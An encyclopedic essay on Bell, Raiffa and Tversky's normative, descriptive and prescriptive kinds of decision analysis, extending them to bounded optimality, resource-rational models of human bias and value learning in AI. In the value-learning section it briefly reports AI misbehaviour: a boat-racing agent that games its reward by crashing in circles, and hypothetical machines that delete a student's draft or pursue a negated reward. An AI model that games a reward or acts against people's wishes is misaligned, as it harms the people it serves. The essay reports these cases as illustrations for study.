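# The normative, descriptive and prescriptive distinction of Bell, Raiffa and Tversky in AI decision-making

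## The three kinds of decision analysis in Bell, Raiffa and Tversky

Decision theory studies how agents choose among options, especially when they cannot be sure what each option will lead to. Economists, statisticians, psychologists and philosophers all work on it, but they pursue different questions. Some ask how a perfectly rational agent would choose, some study how people actually choose, and some try to help people make hard choices. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), David Bell and Howard Raiffa, decision analysts at Harvard, and Amos Tversky, a psychologist at Stanford, gave these pursuits separate names and standards of success. The same questions come up in artificial intelligence, where engineers design machines to make choices, predict people's choices or give people advice.

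Much of the field starts from expected utility. An agent lists the states that the world might turn out to be in, gives each state *s* a probability *p(s)*, and gives the outcome of each action *a* in that state a number *u(a, s)*, its utility, for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of the action is the sum

EU(*a*) = Σ *p(s)* · *u(a, s)*,

and the rational action is the one with the highest sum. There is a theorem behind this recipe. Suppose that someone can compare any two actions, has transitive preferences (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), and ignores circumstances in which the options turn out the same. Such a person, as Bell and colleagues explain, must behave as if calculating expected utilities, even without ever doing the sum.

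### Three questions and three tests

The study of decisions was usually divided into two parts, the normative "ought" and the descriptive "is". Bell, Raiffa and Tversky added a third, the prescriptive, because much of what concerned them fitted neither. They wanted to know how real people, who make mistakes, suffer remorse and cannot make up their minds, could choose better without "violence to their deep cognitive concerns". An adviser cannot work out what to ask such a person from a theorem about ideal agents or a list of the person's errors.

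| Kind of model | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | How would an ideally rational agent choose? | Theoretical adequacy: is this an acceptable idealisation of rational choice? |
| Descriptive | How do people in fact choose, and why? | Empirical validity: does the model match observed choices? |
| Prescriptive | What would help real people to choose better? | Pragmatic value: do people make better decisions with it? |

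Normative theorists work much as geometers do. They lay down axioms, derive the consequences, and see what changes if they drop an axiom. They leave out regret, limited attention and poor arithmetic. Descriptive work belongs to the social sciences, and a researcher can do it without wanting to change anyone's behaviour. Prescriptive advice has to suit the person who receives it, and Bell, Raiffa and Tversky allow that for some people the best advice is to carry on as they are.

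Many authors use "normative" and "prescriptive" as synonyms. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a footnote they limit their own usage to the chapter. The three terms had already appeared together in the title of a conference session in October 1987. Keller (1989) published comments from that session in *Decision research with descriptive, normative, and prescriptive purposes*.

Because the tests differ, an argument against one kind of model may not count against another. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky illustrate this with stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every amount of money, it gives at least as high a chance of ending up with that amount or more, and a higher chance for some amounts. Nobody should choose the dominated gamble, but people sometimes do. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports an experiment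 in which 150 people faced two decisions at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, and 87% took the gamble. Together, the two popular choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Even so, 73% of people chose the worse combination and only 3% chose the better one.

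The violation is a counterexample to any normative theory that permits the popular combination. A descriptive theory must explain the same violation, and would be worse if it ruled it out. An adviser has a practical problem, which is easy to solve in this case by adding the two decisions together before choosing. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined gambles, everyone chose the better one.

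Tversky and Kahneman concluded from such results that no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate. Earlier theorists had responded to conflicting findings by giving up the more debatable axioms, including transitivity, so that one theory could still serve as both ideal and description. That approach fails if people violate either dominance or the principle that rewording a problem should not change the answer, because no one is willing to give those up.

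The same model can be normative, descriptive or prescriptive, depending on what its user wants from it. Expected utility is mainly a normative model, but economists often use it as a first approximation to behaviour, hoping that competition and learning will correct the worst departures from it. Decision analysts use it to guide clients. Bell and colleagues call the line between normative and descriptive work "very fuzzy".

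### Mr Johnson's choice

In the chapter's first example, Mr Johnson has narrowed a decision down to A and C but cannot choose between them, because they differ in so many respects and both involve uncertainty. His adviser makes up a hypothetical option B that is easy to compare with each. Johnson finds that he prefers A to B, and B to C. If he also thinks that his preferences ought to be transitive, he has a reason to choose A. If one intermediate option is not enough, the adviser can use several.

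Bell and colleagues do not regard this as descriptive, because Johnson would then have done it himself. They do not regard it as normative either, because although the adviser borrows transitivity from normative theory, thinking up a helpful B takes ingenuity.

They also distrust the trick, because Johnson may not really prefer A; the adviser may have led him to believe he does. So they suggest trying it in reverse, with an invented option D such that Johnson prefers C to D and D to A. By the same reasoning, he should now choose C. If both attempts succeed, his answers are circular, and the adviser has found an inconsistency rather than a hidden preference.

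### The lung cancer study

The other example concerns a framing effect, in which describing the same options differently changes people's choices. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. In the chapter's version, surgery is treatment A and radiation is treatment B. Of 100 people given treatment A, 90 live through it, 70 are alive after one year and 38 after five. Of 100 given treatment B, all live through it, 79 are alive after one year and 26 after five. Some respondents saw these survival figures, and others saw the equivalent numbers of deaths. Of those who saw the survival figures, 37% chose treatment B, compared with 61% of those who saw the mortality figures.

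Other figures from the study are better known. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% chose radiation when shown survival figures and 44% when shown mortality figures, while Woodhead (2006), in *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, gives 25% and 42%. The chapter's sample sizes match those in the 1982 paper. The percentages probably differ because McNeil and colleagues named the treatments for some groups but not for others, and surgery was more attractive when it was named. The chapter's higher figures for radiation would then come from the groups who saw only A and B, and Woodhead's may be averages over several formats. Tversky and Kahneman's survival figures also differ from the chapter's by a few patients per hundred. In all three pairs of percentages, the share choosing radiation is higher under mortality figures, by between 17 and 26 points.

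An adviser does not strike a balance by showing people both sets of figures. Bell and colleagues report that people who saw both chose much as if they had seen only the deaths, and Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, found the same pattern among patients who saw summary data. When people learned that their two answers were inconsistent, most were inclined to change one but were not clear which.

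Later work suggests that some of the effect comes from misreading. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the study with 150 students and found an even larger gap, with 81% choosing surgery under survival figures and 20% under mortality figures. But some of the students had added up the running totals of deaths after surgery (10, 32 and 66) and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. When the researchers wrote "22 more" and "34 more" instead, the framing effect disappeared. Misreading cannot explain all of the effect, since Woodhead found it among younger adults even with separate figures for each interval. A questionnaire meant to counter the effect worked for her younger participants but failed for the older ones, which fits the chapter's view that advice has to suit its recipient.

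Bell and colleagues offer a more elaborate remedy, for an imaginary Ms Jones. Her adviser represents the choice between treatments A and B as an urn of 100 balls, each labelled with one outcome under A and one under B. The adviser can arrange the labels so that 78 balls show the same outcome under both treatments, and Jones can ignore these because they give no reason to prefer either. On the other 22 balls, A leads to death during treatment on 10 and survival for at least five years on 12, while B leads to death within the first year on one and death between the first and fifth years on 21. The adviser then makes A slightly worse and B slightly better to reach a simpler question, which is whether Jones would give up the certainty of dying between one and five years from now for an even chance of dying in treatment or living at least five years. If she would, she should choose A in the original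 problem too.

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky concede that there are "a lot of 'shoulds' lined up" here. Jones might ask whether, after picking a ball, she would also learn how the other treatment would have turned out. That knowledge could hurt her, and the simplified version of her problem leaves it out.

### Prospect theory and the adviser's dilemma

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, is the chapter's main example of a descriptive model. It replaces both the utilities and the probabilities in the expected utility sum. For a simple gamble that pays *x* with probability *p* and *y* with probability *q*, Tversky and Kahneman write its value as π(*p*)*v*(*x*) + π(*q*)*v*(*y*), where *v* measures gains and losses from a reference point and π is the weight a person gives to a stated probability.

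Bell and colleagues identify three departures from expected utility. First, people think in terms of changes from their current position and are averse to losses. They tend to avoid risk above that reference point and seek it below, which explains why, in the pair of gambles above, people took the sure $240 but gambled on the loss. Second, they do not distinguish well between large sums, so $20,000 sounds a lot like $25,000. Third, they give too much weight to unlikely events and too little to very likely ones.

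Instructors at the Harvard Business School had students work out every problem in terms of final wealth, so that a path that brings in $500 twice counts the same as one that loses $200 and then gains $1,200. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky are uneasy about this practice, even though it comes from their own side. They write that if students feel the loss on the way, forcing them to think otherwise "cannot be right", and that it would be better to make students aware of the tendency and let them decide whether to live with it. Prospect theory cannot settle the matter, because believers in expected utility take it as proof that people need guidance, while those who trust our evolved instincts take it as proof that expected utility is impractical.

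### Utilities that the interview builds

According to Bell and colleagues, a client's utility function emerges bit by bit during questioning, if all goes well. The adviser begins with a few simple hypothetical comparisons, and even these may turn out to be intransitive. The client has to reflect, revise some answers and go on to the next comparison. Bell and colleagues use the term "Platonic myth" for the view that the utilities are already in the client's head and careful questioning uncovers them. Psychologists speak of constructed preferences. *Decision under Conflict*, a technical report for 1989, similarly states that people often construct their preferences while someone is asking about them.

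Decision analysis can change a person's mind. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky recall a decision maker who had already settled on an action and wanted an analysis only to help argue for it, but the questions about his preferences shifted his opinion. They also warn that a client may learn to give consistent answers that do not reflect any real preferences. Sometimes further reflection makes the client more confused.

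An adviser often doesn't need a client's full utility function. If the client wavers between 10, 15 and 20 for some quantity, and the best choice would change only at 40, the wavering does not matter. Herbert Simon observed that people search until they find something good enough, and Bell, Raiffa and Tversky accept that this may be the best working advice when the ideal calculation is too complicated.

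### Mistaken probabilities and reasonable regrets

Incoherent answers do not all deserve the same response. Bell and colleagues are frankly paternalistic about probabilities. Some people rate a nuclear war that starts with a terrorist act as more likely than a nuclear war from any cause, which cannot be right because the second includes the first. Gamblers think they are due for a loss after a few wins, though each roll of the dice is independent of the last. Experts and lay people alike are too confident in their estimates. Bell and colleagues tend to treat all these as errors that an adviser should watch for and correct, and they note that systematic feedback helps.

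Utilities are harder because an incoherent answer may be a mistake here too, but it may also mean that the adviser has left out something the client cares about. For example, Smith's earlier answers imply that she should prefer an even chance of $10,000 or nothing to $2,000 for certain, but she says she would take the $2,000. She would feel terrible if she gambled and ended up with nothing, knowing that she could have had the money.

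If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting $10,000 has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5. Suppose that Smith's answers give $2,000 a utility of 0.4, and that regret lowers the utility of gambling and getting nothing by *r*. The gamble is then worth 0.5 − 0.5*r*, which is less than 0.4 when *r* is greater than 0.2. In that case Smith's choice is coherent, and the model was wrong to count only dollars.

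Bell, Raiffa and Tversky add that Smith may be misjudging her own feelings. She should also consider the delight of winning, and the mixed feelings of taking $2,000 when the gamble was worth $5,000 on average. An adviser might ask what she would pay to be rid of the bad feelings. Putting a price on them may show her that they matter less than she thought, and she may change her mind. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky have no rule for deciding which feelings belong in the model. Regret and disappointment have a fair claim to be included, unlike a miscalculated probability. They ask whether anyone could rank the cases in between, and leave the question open.

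### A criticism of the split, and the missing evidence

*A re-examination of the normative-descriptive distinction in decision analysis* (1989), a short note in *Annals of Operations Research*, is an early criticism of the boundary between normative and prescriptive work. It objects to treating prescription as normative theory tempered by descriptive findings. It expands the definition of a normative rule to include broad imperatives (such as "consider alternatives"), formal axioms (such as transitivity) and prescriptive guidelines for actual decisions. Under this definition, axioms and guidelines can coexist as principles of decision analysis. Findings about behaviour are relevant to all these rules but are most useful for designing and testing the guidelines.

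The objection is a good one against the view that advice is just theory with allowances for human weakness. It has less force against the 1988 chapter, which calls prescription a mixture of the other two "but a lot more", and whose Johnson example depends on an invention that neither normative nor descriptive analysis supplies. Even if guidelines count as normative in a wide sense, there is a reason to keep the categories apart. A guideline can agree with every axiom and still leave people no better off when they try to follow it, and only the test of pragmatic value would reveal that.

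By that test, Bell and colleagues had little evidence for their own method. They could not cite a trial in which 50 people, chosen at random, learned to apply expected utility and then did better than 50 others who had not. Some laboratory results were favourable, but Bell and colleagues did not expect them to convince a sceptic.

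## Bounded optimality as a standard for limited machines

Calculating expected utilities takes time, and the world may change before the calculation ends. Expected utility theory makes no allowance for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a worry that Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory, raised in 1967. To comply with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to work out the digit, even if the work cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could include the cost of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

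AI researchers cannot ignore the problem, because every machine they build has finite speed and memory. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that they ask which program the machine should run instead of which action is best.

### Four notions of rationality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian compared four properties a designer might want in an intelligent system. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility at every instant, given what it has perceived so far. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation.

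Calculative rationality is a weaker standard. A system meets it if it eventually returns the answer that would have been right when it started deliberating. Much of AI theory had aimed at this standard, but a calculatively rational chess program can still take 10^50 times too long to choose a move.

Metalevel rationality is an attempt to account for limited computation. The agent also chooses which computations to carry out before it acts, so that it gets the best combination of thinking and acting. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality. But choosing among computations is itself a computation, and often a harder one than the original problem.

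Bounded optimality is a standard for whole programs rather than for single actions or computations. A bounded-optimal agent's program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its machine could run. Russell and Subramanian apply the standard to programs because "it is over programs that designers have control".

Their definitions of the perfectly rational agent and the bounded-optimal agent look very similar:

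*f*_opt = argmax over all *f* of *V*(*f*, **E**)

*l*_opt = argmax over *l* in *L*_M of *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

An agent function *f* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of perceptions. **E** is the set of environments that the agent may face, and *V* is the expected utility of what happens there. *M* is the machine, *L*_M is the set of programs that it can run, and "argmax" means the choice that makes *V* largest. The top line ranges over every conceivable rule, including rules that no machine could compute in time, and does not include *M*. The bottom line ranges only over programs that *M* can run, and a slow program loses value through its delays.

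A finite machine can run only a finite number of different programs, so at least one of them must be best. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory, or 2^26 bits, which allows 2^(2^26) different programs. Few of these programs play legal chess, but one or more must have the best expected score under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify which.

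### Three procedures and a deadline

The 1995 paper includes a small example. A machine has three procedures for choosing an action. The quick one takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, meaning that the action it recommends has an expected reward of 0.2. The middle one takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. A program runs one or more of them in sequence. At the deadline, the machine carries out the best recommendation it has, or receives no reward if it has none.

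If the designer knows the deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With 3 seconds, that is the quick procedure, worth 0.2. With 6 seconds, it is the middle one, worth 0.5. Running the quick procedure first would then make the middle one finish at 7 seconds, past the deadline. With 10 seconds, the slow procedure is best, worth 0.7.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The slow procedure helps only if the deadline comes after 7 seconds, which has a probability of 0.3.

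| Program | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Middle only | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Quick, then middle, then slow | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the quick procedure finishes at 2 seconds and the middle one at 7. The slow one would finish at 14 seconds, after any possible deadline, so it adds nothing. Several programs tie for the best value, 0.25. Running the slow procedure alone is not optimal, even though it gives the best answers.

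The perfectly rational agent would do far better. One conceivable agent function gives the slow procedure's answer immediately and would earn 0.7 whatever the deadline, so *f*_opt is worth at least that much. Every program the machine can run falls short of that standard, but running the middle procedure meets the standard of *l*_opt.

Russell and Subramanian also simulated a mail sorter, which has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives. An existing sorter used a single neural network. Theirs had 40 networks, with the slower ones more accurate, and they used an algorithm to find the best sequence of networks to run. At about six letters a minute, this sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. It rejected fewer letters because a faster network had usually produced an answer by the time a slower one ran out of time.

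### Where bounded optimality belongs

Bounded optimality is normative in form, since it defines an optimum. Unlike the usual norm of expected utility, it depends on the machine, so a faster processor can change which program is optimal. This makes it similar to prescription, which also has to suit its recipient. It also sets a target that, for any given machine, some program meets.

Bounded optimality is not yet advice, because knowing that a best chess program exists does not help anyone write it. The mail sorter is an easier case because Russell and Subramanian had a method for constructing the best sequence of networks, given the measured speed and accuracy of each network and how often letters arrived. They expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a larger choice of programs.

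For that reason they also defined a weaker standard, under which a program only has to match the best one when given a machine faster by some constant factor. In the three-procedure example, a designer who knows nothing about the deadline can plan for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. The resulting program does nothing at first, then runs the quick procedure twice and then the slow one. On a machine four times as fast, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. The best program on the original machine needs 2 seconds to reach 0.2 and 7 seconds to reach 0.5. The weaker standard is much closer to usable advice, but it requires a faster machine.

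This classification is an interpretation. Russell and Subramanian do not cite the 1988 book, but they do cite an earlier one by Raiffa and Ralph Keeney. They use the words "descriptive" and "prescriptive" in discussing Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. Simon wanted economists to replace their perfectly rational agent with one limited to the information and computing power that real organisms could have. He focused on satisficing, or searching for an option that is good enough. A person who satisfices sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it.

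Russell and Subramanian thought Simon's results had descriptive value but did not produce a general prescriptive framework. Researchers had calculated the best aspiration level for some problems, but had left the rest of the agent's design fixed. Russell and Subramanian seem to use "prescriptive" for a theory of what designers ought to build, which Bell, Raiffa and Tversky might have called partly normative. The criticism partly applies to human satisficers too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out that a threshold that leads someone to buy the first car on the lot is too low, and that finding the right threshold may be as hard as optimising.

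In *Defining Intelligence*, a conversation for the website Edge, Russell (2017) made a similar point about Kahneman and Tversky. He called their critique of rationality empirical, because it rests on experiments in which people fail to be rational in the classical sense. AI researchers are not trying to copy humans, he said, and much of what humans do results from evolutionary accident. Given the familiar gap between "is" and "ought", Russell is right that a list of human errors does not establish what AI should aim for.

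### Human biases as good use of a limited brain

Psychologists have since used the same mathematics to describe how people make decisions. In a 1969 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Tversky had already allowed that a method that violates transitivity may prove superior once the effort of evaluating the options is counted.

Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of his 2018 doctoral thesis, starts from Russell and Subramanian's definition. He replaces the machine with a brain *B* and the program with a heuristic *h*, a mental shortcut from the set *H*_B that the brain can carry out. The resource-rational heuristic is

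*h*\* = argmax over *h* in *H*_B of (E[*u*(result)] − E[cost]),

where E stands for an expected value and the cost is whatever the person gives up by tying up time and attention. A researcher describes the problem that the mind has to solve, assumes a class of algorithms and their costs, and works out which algorithm makes the best trade-off. The next step is to compare its predictions with behaviour. If they do not match, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

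Lieder applied bounded optimality to anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they happened to have in mind. In his model, people start at the anchor and adjust in small steps. Enough steps would remove the anchor's influence, but each one takes time, so the best policy is to stop while the estimate is still biased. The model predicts more bias when delay is penalized more heavily and less when errors are, and two experiments confirmed both predictions. These results give only limited support to the claim that people choose the best stopping point, because people who adjust gradually would stop sooner in a hurry even if they chose a worse one.

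The other main example is people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme events, such as shark attacks. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, explains it as a sampling problem. Listing every outcome of a swim takes too much computation, so a person imagines a few and averages them. If people imagined outcomes as often as they occur, a small sample would usually miss the rare disaster. Griffiths gives the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. Someone who imagines three outcomes in proportion to their probability has a 58% chance of never imagining the gun firing, since (5/6)³ is about 0.58.

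A better policy is to imagine an outcome *o* with a frequency proportional to

*p*(*o*) × |*u*(*o*) − *ū*|,

where *p*(*o*) is its probability, *u*(*o*) its utility and *ū* the average utility of past events. Suppose that a shark attack has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and lies 1,000 times as far from the average as an uneventful swim. The swimmer should then imagine sharks about half the time. The mind can correct for this when it adds up the samples, but with only a few of them some overestimation remains. Lieder found that people did overestimate events more when they rated them as more extreme, as the formula predicts.

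Lieder and his colleagues also had an algorithm search for the best heuristics for choosing among several gambles when each look at a payoff costs money. It found one they had not known of, in which the person looks only at what each gamble pays in its most probable outcome and takes the first that pays enough. In one environment, with payoffs of up to $0.25 and a charge of $0.01 per look, the threshold was about $0.16. Simon's satisficing was thus part of an optimal strategy, and people often used that strategy where it was the best one. On average, though, their decisions were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

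In his 2017 conversation, Russell said of this kind of work that "if you make enough assumptions", you can show that people's so-called mistakes come from a program well designed for the limits of human hardware. The need for assumptions is open to objection, because nobody can directly observe how much effort a thought takes, and a researcher who may keep revising the effort estimates after each failed prediction can probably make most behaviour look optimal.

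The reply is that optimality is used here to find hypotheses. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) introduced the approach as a method for studying the mind, and it can be useful even if people are not optimal. Researchers following Lieder's procedure may also leave a mismatch unexplained once they have modelled the limits as accurately as the evidence permits. The 88% figure is a shortfall of this kind. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar although they know better, Griffiths said that he did not claim to explain all such behaviour.

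This is a good defence of a descriptive model, as long as researchers use independent evidence to estimate the resources that thinking uses and then predict something new, but it does not make the model a norm. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts resource-rational analysis as a method but rejects it as a standard for how people ought to think. Griffiths does draw a practical lesson from resource-rational analysis. If people's strategies already suit their limited resources, training people out of their biases may fail, and changing the environment in which they choose may work better.

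### Whether limits change the norm

Bounded optimality builds an agent's limits into the norm, rather than keeping an ideal norm and excusing those who fall short of it. Philosophers discuss this choice under the principle that "ought implies can". In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth cannot lift it. Most people would say that she has no duty to lift it, though perhaps she ought to phone for help.

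If the principle also holds for reasoning, many familiar norms are too strict. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example was the rule that nobody should hold inconsistent beliefs. Even 140 logically independent beliefs have about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations of true and false, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them. Cherniak concluded that a minimally rational person need only remove some inconsistencies some of the time. That standard may be too lenient, since someone who removed only a few inconsistencies at arbitrary times would meet it.

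Defenders of ideal norms compare them to frictionless physics, which is useful even though it simplifies the world. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argue that some standards apply even to people who cannot meet them. For example, a mother may be psychologically unable to accept overwhelming evidence of her son's guilt, but her evidence still supports believing that he is guilty. They also mention grades that most students cannot reach, a weaker example because some students can. The Internet Encyclopedia doubts that the argument carries over from belief to action, where Beth's case seems more relevant.

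The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a way to keep the ideal by separating norms from prescriptions, much as Bell, Raiffa and Tversky did. For example, Peano's axioms, which define the natural numbers and their addition and multiplication, are the standard for arithmetic for both children and adults, even though the two groups should be taught differently.

The disagreement matters less to someone who builds machines than it seems to. If approximating the ideal means getting as much expected utility as the machine allows, a defender of perfect rationality will choose the same program as Russell and Subramanian, and the two sides will differ only over whether to call it defective. They will disagree in practice if approximating means imitating the ideal agent's reasoning and then trying to speed it up. Russell and Subramanian suspected, but did not claim to have proved, that such designs are poor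 places to start.

Bounded optimality does not fully satisfy "ought implies can" either. Some program always meets the standard, but the designer also has limits and may be unable to find that program. Similarly, the philosopher John Pollock noted that a week with 300 decisions and two options for each allows about 10^90 plans, so he recommended starting with a plan that is good enough and improving it bit by bit. Designers of complex programs may have to work the same way.

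### Ideal agents and the agents that exist

There is a similar division in agent foundations, the part of AI safety research that studies in general terms what agents are and how they reason. *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two increasingly separate bodies of work. Normative researchers try to work out how to build an ideal agent in principle. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible model of the world and every consequence of its actions. AIXI is uncomputable and stands outside its environment, so they ask what an ideal agent would be like if it were part of the world, had limited memory and could change itself.

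Descriptive researchers study the agents that people actually encounter. Their most ambitious aim is to take a low-level description of a system, such as the weights of a neural network, and identify the system's goals and its model of the world. They could then check whether an AI system's goals match its builders' goals, and perhaps change the system's goals. A more modest aim is to understand how goals form during training well enough to guide the process.

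Researchers in the normative branch also once had a practical hope of understanding ideal agency well enough for someone to build a safe AI system by hand. In mattmacdermott's view, this hope had faded by 2023 because ordinary machine learning was advancing too fast. Researchers still expected the ideal case to be easier to understand than the real ones and to provide much of the insight.

A commenter on the post, DragonGod, doubted even that, expecting theories developed without data to fail to describe real intelligent systems. By the tests of the 1988 chapter, such a failure would not refute a normative model, which is not meant to describe them, but it would be a serious objection to using the model to predict what a particular AI system will do. In the same discussion, mattmacdermott compared the two tasks to writing a perfect chess program and summarising how an arbitrary program plays,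 the second of which someone could attempt without knowing the rules of chess.

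## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

A machine that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error, engineers supply this as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action. Reward functions are easy to get wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game in which the machine never finished the course because it had learned to score highly by crashing round in circles.

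Value learning is the attempt to have the machine infer what people want from their behaviour, choices or statements. A leading method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell described in 1998. The machine watches a person act and looks for a reward function that would explain the actions. This requires an assumption about how wants turn into actions, and the usual one is noisy rationality:

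*P*(*a*|*s*) ∝ exp(β · *Q*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *P*(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the person takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward they can expect if they take it and choose optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably they pick the better action. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. When two actions differ in value by 1, the person takes the better one 73% of the time if β is 1 and 99% of the time if β is 5. The machine uses the formula in reverse, to infer what the person values from what they choose. If someone buys a doughnut on two lunchtimes out of three and a salad on the third, it infers that they like doughnuts more and sometimes choose salad by mistake.

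Many human mistakes go consistently in one direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most observers would guess that the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner. Under noisy rationality, it is just as plausible that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

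A machine that infers preferences from people's choices needs a descriptive model of behaviour, because a model that leaves out people's mistakes will lead it to misinterpret those choices. Even an accurate model does not settle which preferences the machine should then serve. Asking whether a machine should model people as they are or as they should be conflates these two issues.

Some authors make this distinction themselves. In health economics, Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference*, calls choosing a medical programme a normative exercise, but measuring the utilities for that choice a descriptive one. In machine learning, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar use all three terms in *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023). They describe observed behaviour in terms of a normative benchmark, and hope the description will help people write prescriptive guidelines.

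### Writing known biases into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) built particular mistakes into its model of the person, including false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward *d* days away counts for only 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, $110 tomorrow counts for only $55, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days counts for $3.44 and $100 in 30 days for $3.23, so the same person would rather wait the extra day when both rewards are about a month away.

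The test case was a map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. A naive planner takes the shortest route to the cafe, not foreseeing the temptation of a doughnut shop on the way, and goes into the shop instead. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, and gives more weight to those that better explain the route taken.

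In one test, the person ended up at the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. A model that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, because the third trip included a detour that looked like an effort to avoid temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought the person preferred the cafe, but the margin of error was 7 points, so opinion may really have been evenly split.

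The other experiments gave clearer support. When 120 people had already seen evidence that the person liked the cafe, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the route. Without that background, people more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference for one shop, and the program ranked the same three explanations highest. But agreement with human judges is a limited test because the judges may be wrong too. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find another standard.

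This approach works only if the modeller has chosen the right bias. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a machine wrongly assumes that the student with the late paper is a hyperbolic discounter. It might then infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine cannot learn both a person's preferences and their biases from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. The machine observes only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

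Suppose that someone drinks tea every morning although there is also coffee in the house. At least three explanations fit perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
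| Indifferent: produces the person's behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

So the tea drinker may love tea, or hate it and always choose what they like least, or want nothing at all. Given a suitable planner, every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, however complicated. More observations do not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can already predict everything the person will do.

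The ambiguity could lead the machine to choose a poor policy. A policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best the machine could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour. But given the behaviour, a programmer can construct each pair in the table with a few extra lines, so all three pairs have programs close to the shortest possible length.

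Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If a planner and a reward function correctly describe a person's biases and wants, putting a minus sign in front of both leaves the behaviour the same, because the signs cancel, and makes the program hardly any longer. A machine that used the negated reward function would try to bring about whatever the person most wanted to avoid.

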